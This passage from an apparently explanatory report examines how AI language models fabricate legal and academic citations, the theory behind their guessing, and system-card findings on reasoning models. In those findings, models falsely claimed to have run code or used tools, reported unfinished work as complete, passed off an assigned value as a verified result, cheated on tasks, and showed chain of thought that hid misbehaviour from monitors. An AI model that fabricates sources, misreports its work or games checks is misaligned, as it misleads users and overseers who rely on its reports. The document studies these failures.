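Naser's own audit covered ten models from seven developers. He asked for papers in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and software compared the resulting 69,557 references with three scholarly databases. Among OpenAI's small models, the share of references the software could not confirm fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, the lowest of the ten models. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the highest. In the two families where Naser could compare sizes within a generation, the larger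 model did better. For example, the share was 33.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 49.4% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini for the same prompts. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained it to cite only when its confidence is high. If so, part of the improvement comes from leaving out references it is less sure of.

These percentages are too high as estimates of pure invention. The software scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a real paper and rejected anything below 80. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it found 71 to be genuine. With the cutoff at 65, Haiku 4.5's rate falls from 56.8% to 22.8% and GPT-5-mini's from 11.4% to 9.3%. Only 6% of the rejected references bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed paper, so the usual error was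 a garbled version of a real paper's citation. With the lower cutoff, OpenAI's newer small models still do better than its older ones, and Anthropic's still do slightly worse.

The totals seem to understate invention too, because some of Naser's prompts supplied a list of real papers to choose from, which makes invention much harder. When models had to recall papers unaided, 55% of citations to classic works and 74% of those to recent ones failed the strict check. All ten models did worse on recent work, probably because fewer documents in their training data mention it.

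The choice of database can matter even more than the cutoff. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked four AI systems' answers to 100 Ukrainian legal queries against both a sparse and a dense database of court decisions. The share of citations counted as hallucinated was 15% to 21% with the sparse database but about 1% or less with the dense one, because nearly all the cases missing from the sparse database were real. The sparse database also produced the wrong ranking, since systems scored better if they happened to cite cases it contained.

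American databases have gaps as well. Liu and colleagues found that CourtListener could not locate about a tenth of the citations in federal appellate briefs written before ChatGPT existed. These gaps affect their eight-generation experiment less because they also used Westlaw.

### The models of late 2026

A model that searches the web can check that a source exists before citing it. Fan and colleagues measured how much this helps in models from around the end of 2025. On questions about research papers, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Even with search, many claims had no support in the source they cited, though that share fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5.

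They did not report the same split for legal questions, only a combined rate that counts a claim as hallucinated if either the reference or the content fails. Without search, the newer GPT-5.2 had a lower rate (33.5%) than GPT-5 in its reasoning mode (46.9%). Search lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly, to 35.6%. Even with search, about a third of the legal claims from these two models were hallucinated. The research-question results suggest that most of these claims cited a real source that didn't support them.

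The strongest evidence on current models comes from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which gave 33 models 500 legal questions drawn from Thai court decisions and checked every statute section they cited against a collection of Thai law. When the models had to answer from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2%. At that rate, if errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about a 2% chance of containing a fabrication.

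These results are far better than those of the ChatGPT experiment, but statutes are easier to cite than cases. Because the sections of a law are numbered in sequence, a model that guesses a number between 1 and 1,400 in Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code will nearly always hit a real section, while a guessed volume and page in a case reporter will rarely match the case name attached to it. The Thai test shows that the best models have almost stopped citing laws that don't exist, even without looking anything up, but not that they would do equally well with little-known American cases.

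Even a model that fabricates no citations can cite real law that doesn't fit the facts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared each model's citations with the sections of law the court had relied on, scoring a perfect match as 1. The proprietary models scored between 0.26 and 0.60 from memory, and between 0.46 and 0.66 with a tool that searched the law. Some of the mismatch is harmless, because a model may cite related provisions that the court had no need to mention.

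Other models released in the same period still invent many citations. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, whose weights anyone can download, made up 53% of the sections it cited from memory, and a sibling model made up 44%. Search cut the rate of invented citations to zero or nearly zero for all 13 proprietary models. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B also had the search tool but never used it, and invented 19.2% of its citations.

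The best models have improved greatly since 2023, but some small or free models have stalled or got worse, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its fabrication rate. Larger models usually fabricate less than smaller ones from the same family, and a search tool helps only if the model uses it. Many people who file without a lawyer use free models, for which the evidence of improvement is weakest.

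That bears on Charlotin's view that better models and tools largely explain the recent fall in court rulings. The timing is plausible because a ruling comes months after the filing, as it did in *Mata*. Rulings in the peak quarter, the first of 2026, would then mostly concern briefs from late 2025, around the time of GPT-5.1, and later quarters would reflect newer models. But rulings would also fall if filers became more careful or judges stopped writing about each fake case. Running the 92 prompts again on the free models of 2026 would show how much of the fall is due to better models.

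## Why does a model invent a source instead of saying it does not know?

In May 2025 Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked the chatbots ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none got the title or year right. They also asked DeepSeek's V3 model for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates in three attempts.

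Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang propose an explanation for such answers in the technical paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining produces a model that fills gaps with plausible guesses, and that the tests developers use afterward reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

### Why pretraining leads to false statements

The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a finished statement is valid. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (V) and some false (E, for errors), and let |V| and |E| be the number of each. A language model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can turn it into a judge by accepting the statements whose probability is above 1/|E| and rejecting the rest. To grade the judge, give it a mixture. Half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training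 text, and half are false statements picked at random. OpenAI's paper proves that for any pretrained model

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements for each false one, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. One person's birthday allows 364 wrong dates, against the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.5%.
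- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text.

If the judge gets 10% of the mixture wrong, the ratio is 0.5% and δ is 1%, then at least 18.5% of what the model writes is false.

When the judge accepts a false statement, the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, so the model will generate it at least that often. When the judge rejects valid statements that are common in the training text, the model's probability for them is too low. Probabilities add up to 1, so the missing share must be somewhere else. At most |V|/|E| of it can be on rejected valid statements and at most δ on accepted statements, so the rest is on false ones. The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mixture.

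The inequality does not force a model with a large δ to make errors. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it predicts ordinary text very poorly. Pretraining drives δ toward zero, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low for the accepted statements could fit the text better by rescaling them. As evidence, OpenAI cites GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning.

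### Facts that appear only once

The inequality matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays and the page numbers of court opinions. A model can reliably get these right only if they appeared in its training text.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a reader goes through 1,000 citations in old briefs, and 300 of them refer to a case that comes up nowhere else in the pile. Then roughly 30% of the next citations the reader meets will be to unfamiliar cases. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. OpenAI's paper extends their result to questions, and to models that can abstain. With at least 99% probability,

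err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr, the singleton rate, is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once in the training data. min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, and δ is miscalibration, as before. The term with N is a margin for chance. It is 0.9 at 10,000 examples, which makes the bound useless, but 0.005 at a billion. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in a large training set, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

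Suppose a model is asked for the citations of little-known Texas appeals decisions, and 30% of the training examples pairing a case with its citation concern a case found in no other example. A reporter series with 500 volumes of 1,000 pages has 500,000 possible locations, and only one is correct for a given case, so the second term is almost zero. A calibrated model would then give a false citation for about 30% of such requests. For a case missing from its training text, the model has learned only the format of the answer. It is unlikely to continue with "I don't know" because briefs hardly ever contain that phrase, since a lawyer who cannot find a citation leaves the sentence out.

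The theorem uses cases that appeared only once to estimate how many are missing from the training data. The model may still get a case that appeared once right, since it may have memorized it. The researchers also proved that some calibrated models have an error rate hardly above sr, so calibration does not force errors on facts that recur.

Other false answers come from a poor model, and a better one avoids them. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But reasoning cannot recover a page number that was never in the training text.

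### Why later training keeps the guess

Post-training could teach the model to abstain, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. OpenAI's researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an honest abstention may score below a passable answer with invented details. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so abstaining is never the best choice, even when a guess is very unlikely to be right.

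The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3), so the guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average. The table gives the average score for that guess and for one that is 80% likely to be right.

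| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 10% guess | 80% guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right or wrong) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

At a confidence threshold of t = 0.9, a model should withhold an answer that is 80% likely to be right. Legal research probably needs a high threshold, but Demir knows of no estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary database search.

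### A familiar name can switch off the refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, decline to answer. They approximated part of the model's computation with 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognizable concept such as Texas. They traced which features contributed to an answer, then strengthened or weakened those features in the real model to see whether the answer changed.

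When the researchers used the model as a plain text predictor, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When they asked the same question in the chat format, it apologized and said it had no definite record of an athlete by that name. The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default for any question in that format, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers "Basketball" for Jordan. When the researchers artificially strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

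The researchers found the same mechanism when the model credited a paper to the wrong person. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the known-answer features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too.

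If legal questions work the same way, the riskiest request combines familiar names with an obscure point of law. In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz asked about a major airline and a major treaty, and he wanted cases on a narrow bankruptcy question. The parallel is a conjecture, because nobody has traced a legal prompt in this way.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found similar recognition signals in another model, Google's small Gemma 2 2B. But the evidence is still thin. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to change the features by large amounts to alter an answer. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

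### When the right holding is missing

Demir tested whether models abstain on legal material when none of the answers offered is right. Each of his 5,314 test items has a passage from an American court opinion that cites a case, with the court's statement of that case's holding left blank, and five candidate holdings. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is correct. In 1,670 items he replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option the right answer.

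The six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (the old GPT-4o-mini) of those 1,670 items. GPT-6 Luna did so in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. When the true holding was available, each model chose "none" in at most 8% of items. The models were therefore more likely to answer when they should have chosen "none" than to choose "none" when they should have answered, as expected from the scoring argument.

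GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence fits that argument less well. In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir asked the model to rate its confidence, and the ratings on wrong picks averaged 0.91. A student who guesses to avoid leaving a blank knows the odds are poor, but these ratings look more like a failure to notice missing information, which is closer to the familiar-name account. The ratings were still useful, because treating any answer rated below 0.90 as an abstention reduced the number of wrong picks.

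Demir tested mostly small, cheap models at their lowest reasoning setting and let them reply only with the letter of an option, so stronger models with time to reason might do better. A wrong answer also pairs a real holding with the wrong case, which in a brief would be a misrepresented citation rather than an invented one.

### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from the consultancy Artificial Analysis, penalizes guessing much as OpenAI's researchers propose. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, and gives one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining. That is the same penalty as a confidence threshold of 0.5. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained or gave a partial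 answer. The questions do have answers, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. That autumn, the firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

Each model's net score and hallucination rate are enough to work out how often it was right and wrong. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48, which gives approximately these results.

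| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 65% |
| Wrong | 5% | 17% |
| Abstained or partial | 37% | 17% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 65 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 48 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 13 |

Opus 5.5 has the better score when answers are marked only right or wrong, but the worse score under either penalty for wrong answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer the model that gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

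The rates have changed fast. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in November 2025, and the next version's rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's rate at maximum effort fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026, so figures from before and after are not strictly comparable. But the rate covers only questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so greater knowledge alone can hardly explain a fall from 88% to 4% in a year. Developers must have made their models more likely to abstain.

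They also have a new reason to do so. According to the AI writer Sebastian Raschka, AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% of the total in version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. With these weights, if a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and never answers wrongly, one more guess raises its expected total only if the guess has a better than 56% chance of being right.

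### Objections to the theory

The inequality applies to pretrained models, but the public uses models that have gone through post-training. OpenAI's researchers accept this, and point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% shows that a general-purpose model can come close. The statistical result therefore explains where the tendency to guess comes from, but the scoring argument is needed to explain why it persists after post-training.

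Even for pretrained models, the predicted rate of false statements depends on assumptions. Any model that gives some probability to every string will sometimes produce a false one, so a useful theory has to predict how often. According to *Innovation* (2026), one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes uninformative once the number of training examples passes a certain fraction of the number of statements missing from the training text. The bound stays informative beyond that point under a further assumption about the probabilities of facts, but real text may not satisfy it.

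The theory about facts seen once also seems a poor fit for court decisions, because a published opinion appears in several databases and in the later opinions that cite it. Demir found that the strongest models have learned much of this material. When he gave them only a case's citation, they chose the right holding from five options in nearly three-quarters of 406 items, against 20% by chance. The theory predicts few errors on such cases, but repetition helps only if a real case answers the request. Schwartz asked for decisions that supported his argument without knowing whether any existed, and no training text lists the cases that courts never decided. The GPT-4o models' low fabrication rates also suggest that obscurity isn't the whole explanation.

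OpenAI's researchers prove that guessing is the best strategy for a test taker under right-or-wrong scoring, but they report no experiment showing that such scoring made any model guess. Demir's results with decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text, are mixed evidence for the scoring argument. TypeSafe trains one of these models, Jev, so that its probabilities match how often it is right. Jev picked a holding in only 30% of the items that had no correct one, fewer than any text-generating model. But it also chose "none" in 26% of the items where the true holding was available, and OpenAI's decision model picked a wrong holding 61% of the time. Training for calibration seems to make some models more cautious, but it doesn't reliably teach them to recognize that an answer is missing.

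The researchers argue that the theory still applies to models that can look up cases, because when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring favors an invented answer over an admission of failure.

The result on facts seen once cannot explain a false statement about something already in the model's context, such as whether a coding agent ran the tests. A scoring rule that gives no credit for admitting failure could still encourage a false report.

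## What did testers find when reasoning models claimed to have used tools?

In one test conversation, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, asked it for more references. The model listed twelve, beginning with a linked "Ultimate Fudgy Brownies Recipe", but none of them existed. o1-preview could not open web pages. In its chain of thought, it wrote that it could not retrieve real addresses and should therefore write plausible ones, and it then presented the links as genuine in its answer.

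The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) includes this exchange. To find such cases, OpenAI had another model, GPT-4o, check o1-preview's reasoning and answers and flag any answer in which o1-preview knowingly gave false information or left out something crucial. GPT-4o flagged 811 of 102,443 answers to synthetic prompts (0.79%), and OpenAI sorted the flags by the reason GPT-4o gave.

- 389 were hallucinations that looked intentional, because the working contained evidence that the answer was wrong.
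- 183 were hallucinations without such evidence.
- 18 were confident answers whose working expressed doubt.
- 221 were mostly harmless, such as answers that broke off in the middle.

The o1-preview hallucinations that seemed intentional mostly occurred when the model was asked for articles, websites or books that it could not look up. Steven Schwartz made the same kind of request in *Mata*, but the ChatGPT he used did not write out its reasoning, so nobody could tell whether anything in its computation marked the cases as doubtful. Testers could read the reasoning text that led to o1-preview's invented links.

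OpenAI found no case in which o1-preview misled a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request, but it called the monitor rudimentary. The monitor was right 92% of the time on a small set of examples. In the large run it flagged fewer than 1% of all answers, so it cannot have wrongly flagged 8% of the honest ones. Either its mistakes were mostly missed deceptions, in which case the true total is above 811, or the small set was harder than ordinary prompts.

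### Transluce's conversations with o3

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. The lab gave o3 no tool for running code. People wrote some of the prompts, and automated investigators wrote others, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to question o3 over several turns. Transluce collected more than a thousand conversations and used a language model to search them for surprising behavior.

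In 71 of the conversations, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. In one exchange, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave a long number that it said it had generated and tested in Python. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 said it had made a mistake copying it. The user then asked for the original number, and o3 replied that it was lost because the Python session had closed, although there had never been a Python session.

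Each of o3's excuses would be believable from a programmer who had run the code, and each made the previous claim harder to check. Similarly, in *Mata*, when Schwartz questioned the cases, ChatGPT told him they were on Westlaw. In both conversations, the user asked the model to confirm its earlier claims, and it responded with more false ones.

Because o3 had no code tool, Transluce did not need a trace to show that the claims were false. The study is therefore good evidence that the behavior exists, but poor evidence of how often ordinary users meet it, since the investigators kept pressing o3 about what it had done. In Transluce's tests of other OpenAI models, the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which do not write out working before they answer. The lab warned against drawing general conclusions from its tests,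 which covered an unfinished version of o3. The version in ChatGPT has a Python tool, so some of its claims to have run code are true.

### Tasks that could not be done

Four months later, OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-5 System Card* that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported unfinished tasks as finished and invented past experiences. The card compared o3 with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, on tasks that lacked something essential, so an honest model would have to report the obstacle. The table gives the share of answers that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

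| Task | What was missing | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Something the job required, such as network access | 47% | 17% |
| Questions that need web browsing | A working browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image | The image | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI broke down the coding results by type of obstacle, and gpt-5-thinking did better on 10 of the 11 types. The missing-image test involves no tool, but it shows the same behavior in its simplest form. In nearly nine out of ten cases, o3 answered as though it had seen an image that had not been provided.

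The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public collection of questions that have no proper answer because they are ambiguous, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. o3 recognized 44% of the unanswerable questions, and gpt-5-thinking recognized 53%. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on the situations in the table, which are coding tasks with obstacles, broken tools and requests with missing content, so the large gains there may partly reflect practice on similar tasks.

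None of these figures measures how often models falsely claim to have used tools in everyday use. Most people who ask for a web search are using a model with a working search tool, and when a task has gone well, the model can report honestly and still report success.

### What the 2.1% in ordinary conversations means

OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations chosen to represent real use. The monitor read the models' chains of thought and flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. These figures include every kind of deception, some of it minor, not just false reports of tool use.

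Using an internal collection of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the answers the monitor flagged were deceptive (its precision) and that it flagged 84% of the deceptive answers (its recall). The recall figure should hold for real traffic if the deceptive answers there resemble those in the collection, but precision also depends on how common deception is.

Suppose a monitor catches 84% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It raises 420 correct flags and 5 false ones in a batch of 500 deceptive and 500 honest answers, for a precision of 99%. It raises about 8 correct flags and 10 false ones in a batch of 10 deceptive and 990 honest answers, for a precision of 46%. Precision falls because a much larger share of the second batch is honest.

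The published rates allow a rough calculation. Let π be the true share of deceptive answers, f the share of honest answers that the monitor wrongly flags, and F the share of all answers that it flags. Then

F = 0.84π + f(1 − π), so π = (F − f)/(0.84 − f)

The table applies this to both models for three possible values of f.

| Honest answers wrongly flagged (f) | o3: truly deceptive | o3: precision | gpt-5-thinking: truly deceptive | gpt-5-thinking: precision |
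|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 100% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 80% | 1.3% | 53% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 60% | 0.1% | 5% |

If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, its precision on o3 is close to the published 81%, but nearly half of its flags on gpt-5-thinking are wrong. Its precision would be 81% on both models only if it wrongly flagged honest answers from gpt-5-thinking less than half as often as those from o3. So the 2.1% rate for gpt-5-thinking could be considerably too high. The improvement over o3 is more certain, because gpt-5-thinking has the lower rate in every row, and false alarms make the gap between the two models look smaller than it is.

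gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category: it more often decided in its chain of thought not to cite sources, even though the developer's instructions required them. OpenAI noted that in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

### ChatGPT from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

A new kind of false report appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The model used its browser tool as a calculator, then behaved as though it had done a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as using the calculator tool to avoid citations. It is harder to catch than o3's imaginary laptop because the trace does contain a call to the browser, so a reader has to check what the model sent to the tool as well as whether it used one.

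In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured calculator hacking and other categories in real ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-5 read the last answer in each conversation along with its chain of thought, using about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The table shows how many answers per 100,000 fell into the categories closest to fabricated tool actions, under OpenAI's own labels. The last column is a forecast, explained below.

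| Category | What it counts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | Misstated tool outputs or invented results | 65.0 | 206.8 | 198.2 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 | 281.2 |
| Claims background work | Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
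| Claims real-world experiences | First-hand experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 34.5 | 15.4 |
| Calculator hacking | Calculations passed off as searches | 11.0 | 35.2 | 1.7 |

False statements about tools became three times as common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, reaching about one answer in 480. False claims of completion hardly changed, at about one in 390. Claims of physical experiences or possessions, which would include o3's claim to have a laptop, became rarer.

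False alarms are a bigger problem here because the behaviors are rarer. A grader that wrongly flagged one honest answer in 1,000 would produce about 100 false flags per 100,000 answers. The actual error rate on GPT-5.2 must have been lower, since the grader raised only 65 flags per 100,000, including the correct ones. Unless GPT-5.4's honest answers are more likely to be wrongly flagged than GPT-5.2's, false alarms explain at most about 65 of its 207 flags per 100,000, and most of the rise is real.

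To forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next answer. They then graded the new answers the same way as the real ones. GPT-5.4 produced 198 false statements about tools per 100,000 answers on these older conversations, close to the 207 in its own conversations. The increase therefore came from the model and not from a change in what people asked. It could still partly reflect heavier tool use, since a model that calls tools more often has more results to misreport.

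OpenAI published its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in the model's system card in March 2026 and concluded that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in misaligned behavior. A tripling in false statements about tools is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, although the rate was still only about 0.2%. The figure of 198 comes from an improved version of the method, which the researchers completed after the release but before they looked at the outcomes.

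The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, including how tools behave. These differences matter especially for false tool reports, because how likely a model is to invent a result depends on what its tools return.

The measurements also leave out much of the setting where false tool reports do the most harm. They cover users who let OpenAI use their data and exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Rates for the same model also varied from week to week, partly because OpenAI changed its instructions to the model. A change from 256 to 259 is well within that variation.

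### An equation nobody had verified

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released in July 2026, was helping with an internal OpenAI research draft. The model changed the draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to OpenAI's monitor, the model knew that this was untrue. When someone challenged the claim, the model inspected the script and found that the script had assigned the known target value instead of obtaining it from the integral cited in the draft.

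This resembles the invented test run, except that here there was a record, and it appeared to support the claim. A script had run and printed the right number, but only someone who read the code could see that the number was an input to the script and not a result. A coauthor who checked that the trace contained a run, or that the printed value matched the draft, would have found nothing wrong.

The case combines cheating and false reporting, which other tests measure separately. Cheating means getting credit for a task in a way its setter did not intend, such as by writing a script that assigns the answer it should compute. A false report is a wrong statement about the work. Either can happen without the other. An agent might copy an answer from a hidden test file and report doing so, or write a correct function legitimately and then claim a test run that never happened.

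GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the evaluation organization METR could not give a clear estimate of the length of tasks the model can complete on its own. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The gap shows how much the model relied on shortcuts, but not whether the model described them honestly afterward.

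From simulations of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would make about 30% fewer false claims of completed work than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and give 10% fewer answers that concealed uncertainty. The simulations showed no calculator hacking, but this is weak evidence that the behavior had gone, given the earlier underestimate for GPT-5.4. OpenAI tested many categories at a loose statistical threshold without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the 10% change in particular could be due to chance.

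In simulations of internal coding work, however, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI mentions instances of cheating and fabricated research results. It suspects that part of the cause is the model's greater persistence at its highest reasoning-effort settings, which OpenAI's staff use widely.

GPT-5.6 Sol's false reports were also harder to detect from the chain of thought. OpenAI tested this with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5's chain of thought often included an explicit plan to answer as though the changes had gone through. GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought noted that the tools were unavailable, but it tended to treat the failure as temporary, consider workarounds or include a plan to disclose the problem. The final answer might then present unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the chain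 of thought would have seen an honest plan, so a check for false reports has to compare the final answer with the trace.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports large improvements in both situations where o3 had failed. In coding tasks selected to provoke dishonesty, OpenAI counted misleading statements about completed actions, access to tools, verification and background work. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, with both models at maximum reasoning effort. On questions that needed a search tool when none was available, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

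OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions against deception that it includes in its own products, so users of those products should see lower rates. The ratios can't be combined with the GPT-5 figures, because the tasks and graders have changed since 2025.

OpenAI also reran 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with both models. Language models simulated the tools, and a monitor graded each result for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 4. At severity 1 or 2, the monitor flagged 13.62% of the tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes typical low-severity misbehavior as overstating confidence or overclaiming success, so false reports probably account for many of these flags. But the monitor tracks eleven categories, and the card's totals don't count false reports separately. At severity 3 or above, it flagged 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's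 examples for GPT-6 Astra at that level involve actions without permission, such as using a service's secret key, not false reports.

Even at the lower figure, the monitor flagged about one coding task in seven, far above the fractions of a percent in ChatGPT conversations. The two settings use different categories and graders, but a higher rate in agent work is plausible because the agent has to condense the many steps of a long coding task into a few sentences for someone who did not watch.

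Two findings in the same document make the improvement harder to interpret. The monitor on the coding tasks judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to the chain of thought revealing less. GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of the repeated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed these signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3, so test recognition alone does not explain the difference at that level.

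The first objection applies less to the test with the missing search tool, because OpenAI judged the final message, which either mentions the broken tool or doesn't. So the evidence of progress on that narrow behavior is stronger than the evidence from the broader monitor.

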